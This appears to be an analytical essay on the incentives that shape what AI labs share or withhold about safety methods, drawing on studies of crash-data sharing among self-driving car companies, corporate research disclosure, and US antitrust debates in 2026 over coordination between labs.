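Companies that make self-driving cars also have safety information that could help their competitors. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 employees of these companies who work with records of crashes and near-crashes. They asked how the companies manage and share the records, what makes sharing difficult and how the employees would like sharing to work.

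Such records could help every company prevent the same accidents, but companies rarely share more than regulators require. Regulators often ask for only general facts, such as the month of a crash and whether it injured anyone. The datasets that companies release voluntarily mostly show everyday driving.

Tools for sharing crash data already exist, and Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of incentive to use them. The data are expensive to prepare and reveal the machine-learning models and infrastructure that a company uses to improve safety. Even sharing them within a company is politically difficult. The employees in the study also saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge for their company rather than a public good.

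These reasons amount to exposure and rival advantage. The interviews therefore support separability as an explanation, but 12 people are too few to show how common these motives are or how much they influence decisions compared with lawsuits or bad publicity.

The findings also apply only partly to AI labs. A car that crashes less often is a better car. Similarly, customers care whether an AI agent deletes their files, so a lab may want to keep its method for preventing this secret. Customers have less reason to pay for a model that slightly lowers the risk of global catastrophe, because everyone bears that risk whichever company's model they buy. If AI labs think like the car companies, they are likely to be more secretive about everyday reliability than about preventing catastrophes.

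Sandhaus and colleagues suggest a virtual platform where companies could share dangerous road situations without revealing how their software handles them. Labs could use Petri's seed instructions the same way. If an agent misbehaved inside a lab, the lab could publish a seed that recreates the situation and keep the original logs private.

Economists have studied how competition affects corporate research in many more companies. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer, linked about 800,000 corporate scientific papers to the patents that cited them between 1980 and 2015. A citation in the company's own patent suggested that it had used the research, and a citation in a competitor's patent suggested that the competitor had benefited. Companies produced more research when they used it themselves and less when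 rivals used it.

We would expect this if companies care about rival advantage. But the economists used papers to measure how much research a company did, so a fall in papers could mean that the company did less research or hid more of it. Only the second would show that companies withhold finished work. Patent citations also miss much of what spreads between AI labs through code and employees who change jobs.

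Joachim Henkel studied disclosure more directly in *Selective Revealing in Open Innovation Processes* (2006). He surveyed 268 people who worked with embedded Linux, a form of the free operating system that runs inside devices such as routers. The licence requires a company to give the source code to anyone who receives its software, but companies can delay this or keep some code separate. On average, respondents revealed about half of the code they had written, partly to get help from outside developers.

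AI labs also reveal some layers of their work and keep others, although no licence forces them to publish. Henkel's results suggest another reason for releasing Petri, to let outsiders add scenarios and fix bugs. This is a weaker reason to publish a method that only works on a closed model, because few outsiders could improve it. If labs publish to get outside help, they would probably put the most effort into releasing tools that outsiders can run and change.

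### Antitrust law

Competition law might explain why labs don't exchange more techniques privately. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests the following legal risks.

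| What the labs do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Test one another's models or share reports of safety incidents | Probably low |
| Exchange release dates or pricing plans | Higher, because this could help them coordinate without a formal agreement |
| Agree to pause development if a model fails a safety test | High, because a court may see this as an agreement to limit output |
| Agree on a minimum price for safer models, or divide up customers | Very high, because courts treat both as illegal per se |

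Section 1 can't explain why a lab leaves a paper unpublished, because a lab can publish without an agreement with anyone. It could only explain a lack of private exchange between labs.

Existing law offers some protection even where antitrust is a concern. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Joint safety testing would probably qualify. An exchange of training methods might too, because the Act covers exchanges of research information, but an agreement to pause development probably wouldn't.

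Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of a lawsuit can discourage even lawful cooperation. US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, which left companies less certain about what they could do. Felstead suggests that this fear may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. But unreleased models are also commercially sensitive, so reluctance to give a competitor an advantage would explain the same choice.

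The legal question became more prominent in September 2026. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination between labs were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

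Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of all such customers. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' leaders, by publicly supporting Amodei's proposals, had agreed to slow down, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

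Some critics think the companies want an antitrust exemption for commercial reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", which suggests an attempt to protect established companies from competition. The same article describes the requested exemption as broad, whereas Amodei's essay asked for a narrow one.

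Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an antitrust exemption for AI, but *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that other senators had tried to put a narrow version into the annual defence bill.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more freedom to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

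The critics' suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree to slow down may also face less pressure to improve their products or lower their prices. But the lawsuit and the question put to the experts are weak evidence that the law prevents labs from sharing methods. Both concern slowing development or coordinating releases, which is much riskier legally than exchanging a safety technique.

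A legal safe harbour, meaning a promise that certain exchanges won't break the law, would be a better test. If the government created one for technical safety work and labs then began exchanging training methods, the law had probably been an obstacle. If they still exchanged only jailbreaks and warnings, fear of helping rivals would be a better explanation.

### What separability explains

The table compares separability with the other explanations for what labs share and withhold.

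| Pattern | Role of separability | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 but not for GPT-4 | Explains it almost alone | None needed |
| Labs released Petri and inoculation prompting in full | Partial | Reputation, little effort, outside help |
| Labs became more secretive about training methods and more open about inspection tools | Partial | Privacy, fear of lawsuits, reputation |
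| Anthropic withheld its classifier code and weights | Partial | Fear of attackers |
| Labs exchange jailbreaks but have announced no exchange of training methods | Partial | Fear of attackers, antitrust law |
| OpenAI published its methods for RLHF and process supervision | Fails to explain it | Reputation, concern for safety, misjudging their value |
| Google DeepMind reportedly held back unflattering research | Fails to explain it | Embarrassment |
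| Labs leave minor results unpublished | Fails to explain it | Effort |

The clearest case is OpenAI's decision to release its GPT-2 autoencoders but not its GPT-4 ones. Releasing the GPT-4 autoencoders would have taken little extra work and might have brought the company more credit. But outsiders couldn't have run them without GPT-4's internal activations, and the files would have revealed the size of the model's internal vectors. High dependence and exposure are enough to explain the decision, although this is only one case.

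The reason for the growing secrecy about training methods is less clear. Many of the prompts used to train InstructGPT came from customers, so OpenAI had a privacy reason to withhold that data. Privacy doesn't explain why it later withheld GPT-4's training method too. OpenAI cited competition and safety for that decision.

Fear of attackers is a better explanation for why Anthropic withheld the classifiers' weights than for why it withheld their training code. Anthropic could have withheld the code because of competition, or because preparing it for release would take work.
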